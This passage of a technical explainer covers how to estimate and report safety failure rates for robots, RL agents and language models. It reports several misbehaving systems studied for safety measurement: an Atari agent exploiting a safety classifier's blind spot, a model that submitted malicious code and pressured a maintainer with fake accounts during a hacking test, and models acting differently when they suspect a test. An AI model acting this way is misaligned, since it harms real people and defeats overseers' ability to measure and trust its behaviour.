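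A simulator can be good at ranking policies and still give the wrong failure rate. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three policies for a robot arm taking an object out of a cluttered space or opening a cabinet drawer. They ran 30 simulated and 30 real episodes for each of 12 combinations of policy, task and scene. Simulated and real task success rates had a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation for safety violation rates was 0.09, so the simulated violation rate gave almost no information about the real one. The same kinds of accident, such as knocking an object over before opening the drawer, happened in simulation and on the real robot, but not equally often.

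Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since a violation rate of 20% measured over 30 episodes has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged the real episodes while a program judged the simulated ones. Even so, a violation rate from this simulator would be poor evidence about the real arm.

### Noticing a change in conditions

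Operators can detect a change in conditions sooner from ordinary measurements than from failures, because failures are rare. Suppose a robot falls in 0.1% of episodes on dry floors and 10% on oily ones. If 1% of the test floors are oily, it falls in 0.2% of test episodes. If 10% of the floors in use are oily, the rate rises to 1.1%. After 100 episodes in use, the operators will have seen about ten oily floors, compared with the one expected from the test, but only about one fall.

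If the test report gives a separate failure rate for each type of floor, the team can calculate the new overall rate without another test. This doesn't work for conditions that the test never included. If a share $q$ of episodes in use is of some new kind and the failure rate in the others is $p$, the overall rate could be as high as

$$(1-q)\,p + q .$$

With $p = 0.2\%$ and $q = 2\%$, that is 2.2%. A claim of 1% therefore fails if more than about 0.8% of episodes are of a new kind, unless someone can show that the policy is reasonably safe in those episodes too.

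### Harms that the cost signal misses

A calibration check counts recorded failures, so it can't reveal a harm that the cost signal misses. If a sensor records only 60% of falls both in the test and in use, the recorded rates will agree even though both are too low. A test of 299 episodes without a recorded fall then puts the rate of recorded falls below 1%, but the true rate could be nearly 1.7%.

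To find harms the cost signal missed, someone has to check a random sample of the episodes marked as safe against better evidence. For the same limit and confidence, this check needs as many episodes as the original test.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used human judgement as the cost signal for agents learning three Atari games. They defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of the slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. A classifier trained on these decisions then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

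The classifier blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it reduced the death rate by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier seemed to work well for 16 million frames. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent without supervision. The agent had learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the classifier didn't detect the danger. Dying at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level, which gave it more points than it could earn on the second. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained classifier reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

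The problem was visible because the game shows when the player dies. If the classifier's outputs had been the only cost signal, the measured rate would have stayed low while the true rate rose. A learning agent tends to find errors in a cost signal, as it does in a cost critic.

Human labels also become more expensive as the agent gets safer. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

$$\text{time per label} \times \frac{\text{all observations}}{\text{catastrophic observations}} \times \text{catastrophes needed}.$$

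In Pong, this was $0.8\text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120$, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 catastrophic examples from such an agent would take 110 days.

### Learning from yes-or-no labels

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, remove the need for someone to watch every action. In their algorithm, SABRE, a person judges between episodes whether certain actions would be safe in states the agent has visited. SABRE keeps every candidate safety rule consistent with the judgments so far, and the agent runs only policies that are safe under all of these rules. SABRE uses these policies to look for states where the rules give different results, and asks the person only about those.

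Yes-or-no safety labels give less information than measurements. If a robot is safe at 1 metre a second and unsafe at 3, the labels don't show which speeds in between are safe. Measuring how close the robot came to tipping over at several speeds would show roughly where the limit is.

SABRE never takes an unsafe action, even in training, if the true rule is among the candidates, at least one safe policy is known at the start, and every label is correct. The corrections needed in Road Runner suggest that the last condition is hard to meet. One wrong "safe" label can eliminate the true rule, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

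A useless policy can also look safe even when the cost signal is accurate. Peng and colleagues tested robot policies that had not been further trained for the benchmark's tasks and found no violation in 78% to 83% of episodes. In half to four fifths of those violation-free episodes, the arm never touched an object relevant to the task. For one policy, training increased the share of episodes with contact from 41% to 84% and reduced the violation rate in those episodes from 54% to 21%. The overall violation rate fell only from 22% to about 18%, because contact became more common. An estimate should therefore include both the overall violation rate and the rate among episodes in which the policy attempted the task.

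### Policies that keep learning after the test

Testing a saved policy may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves while it is still learning. Saunders and colleagues compared their method with an agent that was penalized heavily for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, yet the agent never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, they took an agent that had learned Pong with blocking and counted the catastrophic actions it attempted per episode.

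| How the agent chose actions | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

With learning on, the agent kept forgetting that catastrophic actions were bad and had to relearn this by trying them again. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A test with learning off and the most probable action chosen each time would have found no failures, but that result would have been wrong as soon as learning resumed. The test has to use the same settings as the deployed agent, and any further learning creates a new candidate policy.

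### Models that recognise tests

A language model can behave differently because it recognises a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people while the UK AI Security Institute was testing its hacking skills. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, an estimated rate of 21% with a 95% interval from 10% to 36%.

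In October, the institute published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning for statements that the results of their actions were fabricated.

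| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Runs in which the model stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

These rates could be too high if models attacked more readily because they believed their targets were simulated, or too low if they behaved better because they suspected their own conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the suspicion that it was being tested in only 2% of runs, but the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models attacked less because they were safer or because they recognised the test.

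Suppose the model treats a share $a$ of the test runs as a test and never misbehaves in those. If the measured rate is $m$, the rate in the other runs is

$$\frac{m}{1-a} .$$

If the model misbehaves in 1% of test runs ($m = 1\%$), suspects a test in 90% of them ($a = 90\%$), and misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect one, its misbehaviour rate in unsuspecting runs is 10%. If a test of 300 runs finds no misbehaviour, only the 30 unsuspecting runs provide evidence, and they put the rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, instead of below 1%. This correction is rough because the model is probably most suspicious in the scenarios most likely to elicit misbehaviour, so the unsuspecting runs may be unusually harmless.

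The share $a$ is also hard to measure. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of its conduct. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal state and concluded that awareness of a test had influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Correcting the measured rate requires knowing both the direction and the size of the effect.

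Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for sampling its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original incident in a simulation, with up to 16 additions to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sampled run with all 16 additions.

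They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test. Testers can make the tests more realistic, report separate rates for runs with and without signs that the model suspects a test, and compare both rates with records from actual use.

### Counting misbehaviour during training

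Published rates of misbehaviour during language-model training runs are hard to find. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems that Anthropic already knew about, all from cybersecurity tests, and no others as serious.

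Four incidents in 481 million transcripts does not give a failure rate for training, because many of the transcripts came from other activities and a model without internet access could not have broken into an outside system. The count also depends on how many incidents the scans missed. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts with internet access. Calculating a useful training rate would require the number of training episodes in which the model could have caused the harm and an estimate of the share of incidents that the search detects.

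### What a safety estimate should report

- The quantity, such as the failure rate or the CVaR at level 0.95, and the limit it has to meet.
- The upper bound, its error probability and the method behind it, with the number of episodes and failures. The report should state whether the error probability covers one test or the whole training run.
- The number of candidates tested, and whether the final estimate comes from fresh episodes, since the best-looking result of many is too good.
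- The exact version of the policy, whether it was still learning, how it chose its actions, and any filter that could block them.
- The source of the episodes, how often each condition occurred, and the failure rate in each. For a simulator, the report should add any comparison with real episodes and list what the simulator leaves out.
- Any assumption the proof needs that the data can't confirm, such as a belief about the terrain or a limit on the simulator's error.
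- The definition of a failure, the person or program that judged it, and the number of missed harms in a random sample of episodes marked as safe.
- The share of episodes in which the policy attempted the task, and the failure rate in those.
- For a language model, the share of runs with signs that it recognised a test, how the testers looked for those signs, and the failure rate with and without them.
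- The number of failures in use that would lead the team to withdraw the estimate, and the policy that would then take over.
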